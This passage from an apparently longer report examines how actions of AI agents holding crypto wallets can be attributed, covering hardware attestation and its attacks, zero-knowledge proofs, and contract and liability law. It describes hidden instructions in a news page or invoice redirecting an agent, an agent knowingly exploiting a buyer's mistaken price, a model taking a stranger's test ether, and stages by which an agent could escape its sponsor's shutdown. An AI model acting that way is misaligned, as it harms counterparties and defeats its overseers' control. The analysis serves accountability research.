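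Remote attestation, the fourth step, is the part that outsiders can check. The signed statement, called a quote, contains a hash of the software, the state of the machine's firmware and a field that the program fills in, which for TEE_HEE held the name of the X account. A sceptic has to do four things with it:

- check that the signature leads back to the public key of Intel, which made the processor
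- confirm that the firmware is a version with no known holes
- build the published source code and compare its hash with the one in the quote
- read the code to confirm that it never sends out the key or the passwords

The last check takes the most skill, and a matching hash means little without it.

For a wallet, the program would put the address in the quote. If all four checks succeed, the quote establishes that this code held this key when the processor signed. As long as the code never reveals the key, every later signature from the wallet must have come from the code. In the Lobstar Wilde case, if software in a TEE had generated the wallet's key, Pash could not have made the transfer by hand, though he could still have told the agent to make it.

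TEE_HEE's guarantee was also temporary. Seven days after launch, the program was to print the account credentials to a log so that the administrator could recover the account. Any post after that could have come from a person, even though the original quote was still valid. Nous Research does not say whether the program would also release the wallet's key.

### What a person can still do to an attested agent

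| Way to intervene | Why the quote stays valid | What would prevent or expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Write the prompt | The quote identifies the prompt at most, not its author | Publishing the prompt and including it in the hash |
| Supply the inputs | The hash covers the code, not what the code reads later | A record of every input, made inside the TEE |
| Change the model's answers | The model runs on someone else's computer | A model inside a TEE, or answers that the vendor signs |
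| Update the code | The old quote still describes the old version correctly | Code that never passes its key to a new version |
| Switch the machine off | The quote does not cover the power supply | Several machines with different owners |

TEE_HEE left several of these open, as its developers acknowledged. Its model ran elsewhere, and the program reached it through OpenRouter, which the developers trusted to pass on requests and answers faithfully. Like the other routers discussed in the previous section, OpenRouter could technically have changed an answer before TEE_HEE received it. The developers also wrote that they could not log in to the machine or alter the program, but could still shut the machine down.

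An operator who can block an agent's transactions can sometimes choose what it does. Suppose an attested agent proposes one trade an hour, picking one of eight tokens at random, and sends each signed transaction through a server the operator runs. The operator can read the transactions and discard them until the agent buys the token they want, which will take eight hours on average. The public will see only that purchase, with a genuine signature from the attested code.

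An operator can also give an attested agent a direct order without breaking any of its protections. Suppose an agent manages $100,000. Each morning, its public code fetches a page of market news, passes it to the model and carries out the trade the model recommends. The operator secretly owns the news site. One morning he adds a sentence to the page, visible only to the agent, reporting that a famous fund is about to buy a token he holds. The model recommends buying the token, the code signs the trade, and the operator removes the sentence.

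In this case, the attestation is correct and all four of the sceptic's checks would succeed, even though a person chose the trade. The hash matches, the key never left the TEE, and nobody altered the model's answer. Anyone who read the code would see only the address of a news site.

The same hardware could help expose this. The attested code could save every input and publish its hash before asking the model for a decision. The operator could not falsify this record the way they could an ordinary log. A reviewer who obtained the saved page could replay the decision with and without the added sentence. The operator might refuse to release the page, so ideally the code would publish the full inputs rather than only their hashes.

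### Attacks on the hardware

All of this assumes that the quote is genuine. In 2025 researchers published three attacks that undermined this assumption, each using a device placed between the processor and its memory. The attacks require physical access to the machine but little money. The Hacker News (2025) put the equipment at less than $50 for Battering RAM, which mainly affected the integrity of protected data, and about $1,000 for WireTap, which mainly affected its secrecy. Both worked on servers with an older type of memory.

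The third attack worked on newer servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, report that they built their equipment for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They took a machine that Intel's checks rated fully trusted and extracted a secret key that Intel's attestation system relies on. With that key they could produce valid quotes for software running with no protection. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forged quote with nonsensical measurements still received Intel's highest trust rating, and the researchers demonstrated the attack against a program that verifies quotes on a test blockchain.

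The attack affected every application built on dstack, the framework that TEE_HEE used. That is not evidence that anyone forged TEE_HEE's quote, but it reduces how much a quote can prove about an operator. A company that rents a server in a data centre mostly wants protection from hackers and the data centre's staff, whereas someone who claims that an agent runs without human interference is offering the TEE as protection against themselves, and they may have the machine at home. If people will pay more for a token because they believe its agent is independent, an operator may find it worth spending $1,000 to forge a quote.

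Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report Intel's statement that no update can change how existing processors encrypt memory. The companies' position is reasonable for cloud customers, who already trust the data centre to guard its machines, but it offers little assurance to someone assessing an agent on a server whose location is unknown.

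Companies that build on these processors had to respond more directly. Phala, which develops dstack, said after WireTap that dstack was unaffected because it did not use SGX, the Intel technology that WireTap had attacked. TEE.fail then broke the newer technology that dstack used, and Phala accepted in reply that attestation does not prove where code runs or "who can touch it". Flashbots objected that the researchers had attacked a laboratory copy of its BuilderNet service, and said that operators of the real service must use approved cloud providers. That defence is fair, but it relies on a rule about location that an ordinary attestation quote cannot verify.

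The main change since then has been an effort to prove the machine's location too. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) calls this Proof of Cloud, meaning cryptographic evidence that the machine is in a facility run by an identifiable provider. Google already offers a simple version. Flashbots explains that a quote comes with an identifier for the physical machine, which anyone can look up in Google's public register to see whether the machine belongs to Google. If an operator extracted a key from a server at home and used it to forge a quote, the identifier should belong to the home server and the lookup would fail.

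Other providers need a method of their own or a shared standard. Intel has designed a standard in which a provider signs a statement that a particular machine belongs to its fleet, but Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* reported no known date for its introduction. Flashbots has a prototype, running on Google Cloud, of a more thorough protocol that checks the host's software as well as its location. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* lists Phala and Flashbots among the members of an alliance that promotes such checks.

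Proof of location moves trust from the operator to the cloud provider, which could still attack the machine or help someone else do so. Some attacks don't need physical access. Intel's *TDXRay* (April 2026) describes research in which a malicious cloud host could infer sensitive data by watching how a protected program used shared parts of the processor. Intel says that careful programming inside the TEE can prevent this. Proof of location also helps with attribution because it identifies the provider whose billing records an investigator would need to request.

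### Proofs that a model produced an output

Unlike attestation, which relies on a chip maker's signature, a zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics. The prover runs a program on private data and generates a short proof along with the output. The verifier uses the proof and a fingerprint of the program to check that the program produced that output, without rerunning it or seeing the private data. For example, a company could publish a hash of its model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and later prove that those weights produced "buy" from a given input. It would be practically impossible to make a proof that passes after changing the weights or the answer.

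Tapping a computer's memory does not help anyone forge such a proof, though it could reveal the private data. Xia and colleagues describe a method that needs less computation: accept a result unless somebody objects within a set period and proves it wrong. This works only if someone else can repeat the computation and does so.

Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, used zero-knowledge proofs to bind an agent to its key on Solana's devnet, a test network whose currency has no monetary value. The agent is a very small neural network with 416 weights, which takes in five numbers and puts out five. Software calculates the weights from the agent's private key, and nobody trains them. The system works as follows:

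1. **Registration.** The operator's computer proves that the agent's public key and a hash of its weights came from the same secret. A program on Solana stores the public key and the hash.
2. **Computation.** At each step, the operator's computer runs the network and proves that weights with a certain hash turned the previous internal state and some inputs into a new state. It signs the result with the agent's key.
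3. **Checking.** The Solana program verifies the proof and the signature. It also checks that the hash matches the registered one and that the step continues from the last recorded state.

The agent completed 166 steps in 2.36 days, about one every 20 minutes. The operator's software restarted twice and resumed from the on-chain state, and Solana rejected none of the steps. In a separate timing test on one graphics card, a proof took 39 seconds on average. Checking a step on Solana used about 247,000 compute units (the network's measure of work), less than a fifth of the limit for one transaction.

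In further tests by Suzuki, the system rejected a resubmitted proof, missing or incorrect signatures, and a step computed with different weights. When two valid steps continued from the same state, it accepted only the first. Suzuki ran these tests with the agents' own keys, so they show that the software enforces its rules in the cases he tried, not that it withstood a determined attacker.

The check on the weights is the most useful part for attribution because it applies even to an operator who holds the key. With only an ordinary signature, the operator could replace the model and continue under the same address, but the Solana program would reject the replacement. The operator cannot change the program's rules either, because Suzuki permanently gave up the power to update the program on 2 August 2026, which anyone can confirm on the chain.

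The operator still has much control. In the main version of the system, the inputs are private and the operator's computer chooses them. In the reported run, the inputs followed a fixed schedule. But an operator with the key can calculate the weights, test millions of inputs in advance, and submit the set that produces the output they want. The proof would be valid because the network did produce that output. This is the same as the news-site trick, except that the operator can search for a suitable input by calculation.

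A later version of the system requires the inputs to be signed with a registered key. In the reported runs, the operator also held that key, and Suzuki acknowledges that the signature does not show that the inputs are true or that the signer is independent.

Suzuki acknowledges that the agent's private key sits unencrypted on one computer, so the operator can halt the agent by withholding the next step or take control of it by copying the key. The record ties each step to a registered key and the agent's weights, but he writes that it "does not identify a human operator or physical host". He suggests either keeping the key in a TEE, which would again require trusting the hardware, or dividing it among several computers so that none has the whole key, but he has built neither.

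Model size is another obstacle. Suzuki acknowledges that for a network with only 416 weights, it would take less work to publish the weights and let everyone repeat the calculation. He expects proving to require a fixed amount of work plus an amount that grows roughly in proportion to the model's arithmetic. A language model with 7 billion weights has about 17 million times as many. Even if only a hundredth of a second of the 39-second proving time grew with the network, this method would need about two days to prove a single token of text. Systems designed for large models should be much faster, and Suzuki cites other work that proves a language-model agent's whole run, including its use of tools.

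Even a fast proof would show only that the model ran as stated, not that it would resist an operator's hidden instruction. Xia and colleagues observe that current proof systems cannot formally verify a language model with 13 billion parameters against its specification, though a rule-based bot can be verified this way. An investigator would still need to see the inputs behind a disputed trade.

### ERC-8004's missing registry

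Besides registries for agents and ratings, the ERC-8004 standard describes a Validation Registry, where people can request an independent check of an agent's work and validators can record the result. A validator might repeat the job with its own money at stake, verify a zero-knowledge proof, or check a TEE's attestation.

As of the last clear reports, the registry was not in use on the main networks. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), updated on 26 April, listed it as running only on test networks while a working group finalised the procedure for TEE attestation. Xiong and colleagues observed no deployment on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain or Base up to 13 May 2026. An agent's entry in the main register therefore does not show that anyone has checked its code or hardware. If an operator claims that an agent has passed ERC-8004 validation, the first things to request are the address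 of the registry contract and the transaction that recorded the result.

Once the registry is running, an entry's value will depend on who made the check and what they tested. Quicknode (2026) warns that nobody can audit the basis for a "safety" score unless the request links to a definition of the test, and it advises watching for validators who give every agent between 95 and 100. Operators who can fund wallets to write favourable ratings can presumably fund validators too. The most useful entries would give the code's hash, the wallet address in the quote and the machine's identifier, because a second validator could then repeat the check without relying on the first.

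## Who answers for what an agent's wallet does?

An operator can be responsible for a payment even if the model provably chose it by itself. Many legal rules depend on who used or controlled the agent or who was careless, so a claimant relying on them doesn't have to show who or what chose the payment. Other rules, especially those on crimes of intent, depend on what a particular person knew or wanted.

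| Area of law | What usually links a person to the payment | When the choice itself matters |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Using the agent to make the contract | When one side says the other knew it was making a mistake |
| Civil harm | Carelessness that caused the loss | When the claimant alleges a deliberate wrong |
| Money-laundering duties | Running a business that holds or moves other people's money | Rarely |
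| Crimes of intent | Knowledge or intent | Nearly always |

This affects how much an investigator has to prove. The earlier example had four uncertain steps from an address to a decision, each right nine times in ten. A claimant who only has to identify the person in control can stop after three steps, with about a 73% chance (0.9³) of being right instead of 66%. Either figure might satisfy a civil court, which usually asks whether something is more likely than not, but both are far below proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts don't normally multiply probabilities like this, though.

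### Contracts that an agent makes

American rules on contracts made by software are older than language models. The main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for the states from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances.

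Section 2 of the Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means "used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records" without an individual's review. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. The official comment explains that the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machines.

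Under Section 9, an electronic signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which according to the comment includes the acts of the person's electronic agent. One of the comment's examples is a computer that orders goods when stock runs low. According to the comment, the rule ensures that nobody attributes a signature to a machine instead of "the person operating or programing the machine". With an AI agent, the operator and the programmer may be different people, and the programmer may be an open-source developer who doesn't know about the purchase. According to another comment, whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results, which suggests that the operator is responsible for what the agent does.

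In that comment, the drafters justify the rule by saying that a tool has no volition of its own. They foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. They did not explain who should answer for such an agent.

A signature from the agent's key is evidence under section 9, but the operator can rebut it. Under the comment, public and private keys can help connect a person to a record, and proof of a security procedure might be necessary to overcome a claim that a hacker intervened. If a thief signs with a stolen key, the signature is neither the operator's act nor the agent's. An operator whose agent followed a stranger's hidden instruction is probably in a weaker position, because the operator's own tool signed.

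The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), from the UN's commission on trade law, sets out a newer version of these rules. The commission adopted it on 11 July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to states on 4 December. The model law has no legal force until a state enacts it.

Under article 7 of the Model Law, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Under the accompanying guide, courts should look for whoever has the strongest link to the action, using factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person need not have known about the action, and an unexpected result alone doesn't prevent attribution. The guide's "operator" can be a company that offers the system as a service, so the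 operator in that sense may not be the person who has to answer for the action.

Attribution under article 7 does not settle liability, which depends on other law. Under the optional article 8, the other party cannot rely on an automated action if the person it is attributed to could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that this person didn't expect it.

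Suppose hidden text on a web page makes an office's AI purchasing agent order 500 laptops from an honest shop. The guide says article 8 covers interference by third parties, but the office would still be bound unless the shop had reason to suspect that something was wrong. If the shop had planted the text itself, it could not hold the office to the order, provided the office could show that it couldn't reasonably have expected such a trick. Showing this gets harder as prompt injection becomes better known.

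Under the 1999 Act, a person's mistake is easier to undo than a machine's. A person who mistakenly orders 1,000 items instead of 100 from a seller's electronic agent can cancel if the agent gave no chance to correct the error and the person reports it promptly, follows the rules on returning the goods and hasn't benefited from them. An operator whose agent makes the same mistake generally must rely on the ordinary law of mistake, unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors.

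### Whose knowledge counted in *Quoine v B2C2*

The law of mistake can require a court to decide what someone knew about a trade that nobody saw. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which involved trading programs that followed fixed rules and used no AI model.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that Mr Boonen had programmed with fallback prices for times when the exchange had too few orders. One was 10 bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. On 19 April 2017, the exchange's pricing program failed because Quoine had not made necessary changes to several systems. The exchange then closed some customers' leveraged positions and placed orders to buy ether for them at the best available price, which was B2C2's. Quoine later reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued because filled orders were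 irreversible under Quoine's terms.

Quoine argued that its customers had traded by mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knows of the mistake. If the other side merely ought to have known, a court can set the contract aside only if that side also behaved unconscionably.

Nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades until after they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority chose the programmer's, reasoning that a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, does only what its programmer told it to do. The question was therefore whether Boonen, when he set the price, knew or should have known that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and meant to take advantage. The trial judge had found that he didn't. Boonen had wanted to protect his software in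 unusual conditions and had not ruled out genuine trades at that price. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that four judges upheld Quoine's liability.

The majority counted what the programmer knew when writing the program, as well as anything that the programmer, or the person running the software, learned before the contract was made. Someone who discovers that a program is profiting from other people's mistakes and leaves it running for that reason can't rely on having been innocent when they wrote it.

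The majority also rejected the defence because the customers had been wrong about whether the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. The court said this might be enough to decide the common-law part of the case, but went on to examine knowledge assuming there was a relevant mistake. The programmer test may therefore carry less weight as precedent than its fame suggests.

The dissenting judge, Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. B2C2's staff saw the problem the next morning and emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance described computers as "outworkers, not overlords" and would have let Quoine cancel the trades, since nobody had suggested that this would harm a third party. The majority's response to this sort of argument was that both sides had chosen to trade without a final human check, and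 that a court should not add one afterwards.

### Applying *Quoine* to a language model

*Quoine* is hard to apply to an agent because the operator usually can't foresee the model's choices. The trial judge noticed the difficulty and expected the law to develop, particularly where a computer "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". SCL's *Explainable machine learning* also doubts that a programmer's knowledge is the right test for decisions made by machine learning.

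The distinction between deterministic and non-deterministic software is not quite enough to settle who is responsible. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* says that a deterministic program produces the same output from the same input, and that each of its steps reflects a decision by the programmer. A language model can have the first feature without the second. With randomness switched off, it may repeat its answer to a given prompt, although no engineer at the vendor chose that answer and the operator could not have predicted it.

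Suppose an operator tells an agent to sell data reports at the best price it can get. Another company's agent misplaces a decimal point and offers 5,000 USDC for a report that normally costs 5. The seller's agent logs that the buyer has probably made a mistake, and accepts at once. A human seller who thought the same would lose the money, because they knew about the mistake. Under the majority's test, the operator could probably keep it, because no person knew.

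After the trial, the legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had similarly warned that anyone who traded through software might become immune to the law of mistake. The majority's answer works when a person designs software to exploit errors, but less well when the model generates that strategy on its own. Mance's test would let the buyer cancel, and so might article 8 of the Model Law, because the operator should have known that nobody meant to pay a thousand times the usual price.

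A court could also treat the model's log as the operator's knowledge, much as courts treat some employees' knowledge as their company's, but this would be new. UNCITRAL considered a rule for determining the state of mind of someone who uses an automated system, but left the matter to judges. Mance's approach may also be of limited use elsewhere, because he relied on a power to set contracts aside that English courts, on balance, appear not to have.

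### Civil harm and California's AB 316

Someone who loses money because of an agent but has no contract with its operator would usually claim negligence. They have to show that the operator owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the loss. An operator can be careless without choosing the payment, for example by giving the agent a large balance and no spending limit. According to a floor analysis for the California Legislature (2025), California law generally makes people responsible for harm they cause through lack of ordinary care.

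Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant facing such a claim who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and according to the law firm Baker Botts it took effect on 1 January 2026.

AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an agent acted on its own, but it does not itself make anyone liable. The claimant still has to prove the case, and the defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A company can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did. Since the same facts can support both arguments, courts will have to decide how specific the foresight must be. Any operator could predict that an agent with no spending limit might send money to the wrong place, but few could predict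 that it would send 20,000 USDC to a particular stranger.

OpenAI's use of a stranger's test ether shows how liability might work. If the ether had been worth something and its owner had sued in California, OpenAI could not have defended itself by saying its model had acted autonomously. It could have argued that the theft was unforeseeable, or that the owner was partly to blame for using a widely known recovery phrase.

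AB 316's definition of AI covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. A script that sends 10 USDC every Monday probably falls outside it, so a defendant could in theory avoid the law by proving that no model was involved. This would seldom help, because a court is unlikely to accept that a fixed script acted autonomously.

American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss when the victim has no contract or other special relationship with the defendant. The customer of an agent service has a contract with the operator but perhaps none with the model vendor or the wallet company. A contract may also limit how much the company that signed it has to pay.

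### Duties to identify customers

Money-laundering rules apply mostly to businesses that hold or move other people's money, no matter who chooses the payments. In guidance issued in May 2019, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, treated companies that hold customers' cryptocurrency as money transmitters. These companies must register, run an anti-money-laundering programme, report suspicious activity and verify customers' identities in certain transactions. FinCEN excluded firms that only supply wallet software, people who spend cryptocurrency on goods for their own use, and companies that hold one key as a safeguard but can't move the money without the customer's key.

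Because of these distinctions, it matters legally who can sign for a wallet. A company that can sign for its customers, even if it calls the wallet "non-custodial", has a stronger duty to know them than one that only publishes software. An operator may also become a money transmitter if its agent takes in customers' money and forwards it to others. Letting a model decide each payment would not prevent this. In the same guidance, FinCEN said that when a decentralised application transmits money, the duties can fall on the application, its owners or operators, or both.

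The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025 and takes effect by January 2027, extends customer-identification duties to American issuers of payment stablecoins. An issuer knows the customers who buy coins from it directly, but the coins may change owners many times before an agent spends them, so the issuer's records may not name the agent's operator. These duties still help with attribution because they create a record before anything goes wrong.

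### Control shared among token holders

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group of token holders who vote on how to run a piece of software. In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued a DAO that had no company behind it.

The company bZeroX built software for leveraged cryptocurrency trading. In August 2021 it handed control of it to a DAO, later renamed Ooki. The CFTC sued the DAO in September 2022 for offering trades that only registered firms may offer and for failing to run a customer-identification programme. On the same day, bZeroX and its two founders settled related charges for $250,000.

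Judge William Orrick ruled in December 2022 that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group of people who act together for a common purpose without forming a company. The CFTC had delivered its papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and through an online forum. The DAO never appeared in court, and in June 2023 the judge ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

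This was a default judgment, so nobody argued the DAO's side at a trial. It also left open whether an ordinary token holder would have to pay. The CFTC had described the association's members as the token holders who voted. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented from the decision to sue, objecting that this description could make someone liable for a vote unrelated to the violation.

If token holders could vote to change an agent's instructions or replace its key, a court might treat them as an association in the same way. The votes are often public, but they come from addresses, so the CFTC's approach would still require somebody to link those addresses to people. Owning a token connected with an agent is a much weaker reason for holding someone responsible. For example, GOAT's holders could profit from Truth Terminal's posts, but Ayrey controlled the agent's wallet.

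### Crimes of intent

Fraud, theft and money laundering generally require a guilty state of mind, which prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt, so showing that an operator controlled the wallet is not enough to convict. An operator who tells an agent to promise investors a guaranteed profit has left evidence of intent in the prompt. If the operator only said "raise money for this token" and the model added the promise, the operator may have been reckless or careless without intending to defraud anyone.

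The operator's conduct after writing the prompt can matter more than the prompt itself. If the operator read the model's messages on Monday and let it continue until Friday, a prosecutor could argue that by then they knew about the fraud and wanted it to continue. Deliberately avoiding the logs might not protect the operator. In *Quoine*, the Singapore Court of Appeal equated wilful blindness, or shutting one's eyes to the obvious, with actual knowledge, and American criminal courts apply a similar doctrine.

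An objective test of dishonesty still depends on what the defendant knew. Mance described the English approach, in which a court first establishes what the person knew and then judges their conduct by ordinary standards of honesty. An operator who knew nothing of a payment can't be found dishonest merely because the payment looks dishonest.

Complete evidence that a model chose to steal would not by itself give prosecutors anyone to charge, because existing criminal law does not recognise software as a person with a guilty mind. The vendor and operator may both lack one too, but some offences require less proof of intent. Under the US law against unlicensed money transmission, for example, a prosecutor has to show that the defendant knowingly ran the business, but not that they knew it needed a licence.

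### Three answers to one loss

People who agree on what the law says may still disagree about who should bear a loss. Suppose Rosa, who owns a café, puts 20,000 USDC into a wallet from which an agent pays her suppliers. Her daily bills never exceed 500 USDC. A small company operates the agent, using a vendor's model and a wallet company's signing service. The agent misreads an invoice and sends the whole balance to a stranger, who disappears.

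One position is that whoever deploys an agent should pay for the losses it causes, however careful they were. The operator chose to use the agent, profits from it, and can set its limits or switch it off. The rule is also easy to apply, because Rosa only has to prove who deployed the agent and what it did. The guide to the Model Law starts from a similar principle for contracts, that a business bears the risk of its automated system's output.

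Others would divide responsibility among the operator, the developers and the wallet company. Vendors know more than their customers about how models fail, and wallet companies decide whether a new wallet has a spending limit by default. An operator can't fix a flaw in a model that it only rents. AB 316 fits this position because it covers developers as well as users and allows a court to compare their fault. But Rosa may need several expert witnesses to show who did what, and companies that might have to pay for harm done by strangers' agents would raise prices or turn small operators away. Open-source developers can't do either, since they have no customers to charge and can't stop a copy that someone else is running.

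Critics of strict rules object that they make people pay for outcomes they could neither foresee nor prevent. They would make the operator pay only if it had been careless. Defenders reply that civil damages compensate the victim and need not imply blame, and that a business can insure against a rare loss more easily than its customers can. That reply is persuasive for a company with many customers but less so for a hobbyist who gives an agent away, and it doesn't justify criminal punishment.

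Spending limits reduce the practical difference between strict liability and liability for carelessness. In the 1947 American case *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it prevents. If the chance of a misdirected payment is 2% a year, the expected annual loss without a limit is 400 USDC (2% of 20,000). A limit of 500 USDC a day cuts this to about 10 USDC, assuming somebody notices within a day. An operator that refused to spend 50 USDC a year on the limit would therefore be careless, and would owe nearly all of Rosa's loss under either rule. With the limit in place, the two rules would differ only over the 500 USDC that could still be lost. The choice of rule matters more for an agent that has to make large payments to do its job.

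The table shows how the three positions would divide Rosa's loss. The shares in the middle column are invented, and each company pays only its own.

| Case | The operator pays, careful or not | Everyone at fault pays a share | The operator pays only if careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known operator; the agent misreads an invoice | Operator 20,000 | Operator 12,000; wallet company 5,000; vendor 3,000 | Operator 19,500; Rosa bears 500 |
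| Known operator; a thief takes the key from the wallet company | Operator 20,000, which it may try to recover from the wallet company | Wallet company 20,000 if it alone was careless | Operator nothing |
| Unidentified operator; the agent misreads an invoice | Rosa recovers nothing | Wallet company 5,000; vendor 3,000 | Rosa recovers nothing |

The objection to strict rules is strongest when a thief takes the key from the wallet company, since the operator could have done little about that company's security. Making the operator pay would still spare Rosa from having to find out whose computer leaked the key, and the operator could then try to recover the money from the wallet company. But if the company's terms excluded such claims, even a careful operator would bear the whole loss from the company's poor security.

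Suppose instead that a stranger had hidden instructions in the invoice to hijack the agent, as outsiders have done to real agents. A negligence rule would give much the same result as for the misread invoice, because the operator could have expected such an attack and limited the damage. Under a sharing rule, the thief would bear most of the blame, which would do little for Rosa unless someone found the thief or the court made each careless company liable for the whole loss.

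When nobody can identify the operator, the choice between strict liability and negligence makes no difference to Rosa. Sharing liability would give her 8,000 USDC, but only if she could prove that the vendor and the wallet company owed her a duty and were at fault, and they might have done nothing wrong. Their records could be worth more to her than their shares, because if the records named the operator, she could claim the rest from that person.

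A law could instead require operators to lock up a deposit before their agents handle customers' money. If the operator had put 20,000 USDC into a contract account from which an arbitrator could pay claims, Rosa could recover her loss without knowing who the operator was. The deposit would have to cover all the customers who might claim at once, which would make it expensive. An operator who was willing to lose the deposit could also open a new wallet and start again under another name.

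## What evidence supports a claim that an on-chain agent acts on its own?

People use "autonomous" for at least five different claims about an agent. Proof that nobody approves an agent's payments is easily mistaken for proof that nobody can switch it off, but the two claims need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody approves each transaction | Wallet rules that let the agent's key pay alone, and complete records with no human approvals | A person's approval in the wallet company's log |
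| The model chooses the action | Complete inputs that leave the choice open, and replays in which the model usually makes the same choice | An operator's message that names the payment, or a script that fixes it |
| The model chooses the goal | An aim that no instruction contains, and that the model pursues even when it doesn't help with the assigned task | An instruction that sets the aim |
| The operator cannot redirect the agent | Published, attested code that gives the operator no way to change the code, instructions or inputs | One change by the operator after launch |
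| The operator cannot stop the agent | The agent's survival of a genuine attempt by the operator to shut it down | One successful shutdown |

Some of these claims can be true of an agent while others are false. Suppose a contract lets anyone trigger a payment of 10 USDC each Monday, and nobody can change the contract. The payments need no approval and the contract's creator can't stop them, but no model is involved. A trading agent on a laptop may choose every trade, yet its owner can stop it by closing the laptop. Xia and colleagues call an agent "fully autonomous" if it plans independently, manages its own funds and signs without human approval. Their definition doesn't specify whether the operator can redirect or stop the agent.

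The claim about goals is particularly hard to support, because a model may adopt a smaller aim as a step towards the one its operator set. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, point out that money helps with nearly every goal, so agents with very different tasks may all try to acquire it. Suppose an operator tells an agent to win followers for a band, and the agent begins trading tokens. A reviewer could rerun it with the same instructions and an advertising budget. If the trading stops, it was probably a way to pay for advertising. If it continues over repeated runs, the aim may have come from the model, though the vendor could have put it there in training.

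### What a wallet adds

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the research group IC3, traces part of the confusion to AI researchers and people who work on blockchains using "autonomous" differently. In AI research, an autonomous agent acts on its own perception, learning and experience instead of strictly following fixed rules, which the survey calls intelligence autonomy. People who work on blockchains call a program autonomous if others can't easily tamper with it, censor it or shut it down, which the survey calls execution autonomy. Modern agents already have substantial intelligence autonomy, but not necessarily execution autonomy, because an administrator can switch off their servers.

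Allen and colleagues argue that giving a model a wallet makes it neither more intelligent nor harder for its operator to turn off. The wallet lets software pay and trade without waiting for a person's approval. Banks and card companies can offer the same automation through their own software, without a blockchain.

This argument is convincing about the wallet itself, but Allen and colleagues accept that the payment network can make a difference. A bank may close an account when it finds no person behind it, whereas Ethereum accepts a valid signature from anyone. But Circle and Tether, which issue the largest stablecoins, can freeze their tokens and have done so to comply with sanctions, according to the survey. If an agent holds only USDC, Circle can stop it from spending even when its operator cannot.

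If an agent's code is secret, a TEE's quote can't show that the operator is unable to redirect the agent. Allen and colleagues explain that a zero-knowledge proof doesn't fully solve this problem. Such a proof could establish that some secret code has no hidden channel for the operator's orders, but not that the running agent uses that code.

The survey describes a possible solution in which a language model inside a TEE reads the secret code and reports on it. The hardware signs the report together with the code's hash, so a later attestation quote with the same hash links the report to the running agent. Allen and colleagues leave open how reliably the model would catch code written to deceive it.

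*Agent-to-Agent Finance* likewise warns that a blockchain doesn't make an agent trustworthy or settle who is legally responsible for it, and calls for off-chain logs and controls as well.

### The case for agents that nobody controls

Some researchers and developers think agents can do much more than make automated payments. In *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed 13 people with experience deploying decentralised agents and analysed 10 public recordings. They distinguish autonomous agents, which work without continuous oversight but may still be open to takeover by somebody, from sovereign agents, whose decisions no higher power can override.

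One developer told Hu and colleagues that an agent his team had built ran entirely in a TEE, and that its developer could not open its email or X account. But he also described a system in which one key, several keys or the votes of a DAO govern updates, and whoever has those keys or votes can redirect the agent. Another interviewee, a manager at a decentralised-finance company, doubted that such agents were decentralised at all, because their models and logic don't run on a blockchain and they interact on centralised platforms. These interviews show what practitioners believe about their systems, but anyone who wanted to verify a particular agent would still have to examine its code and find out who can update it.

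According to Hu and colleagues, at least two parties can stop an ordinary agent. The owner can stop paying for it or shut it down, and the model vendor can ban its account. If the agent runs an open model on rented hardware, the vendor can no longer stop it, but the hardware's owner can.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out how an agent could escape the remaining switches in four stages:

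1. **Tool-assisted.** A sponsor supplies the agent's accounts, money and computing, and can end it by stopping the program or revoking its logins.
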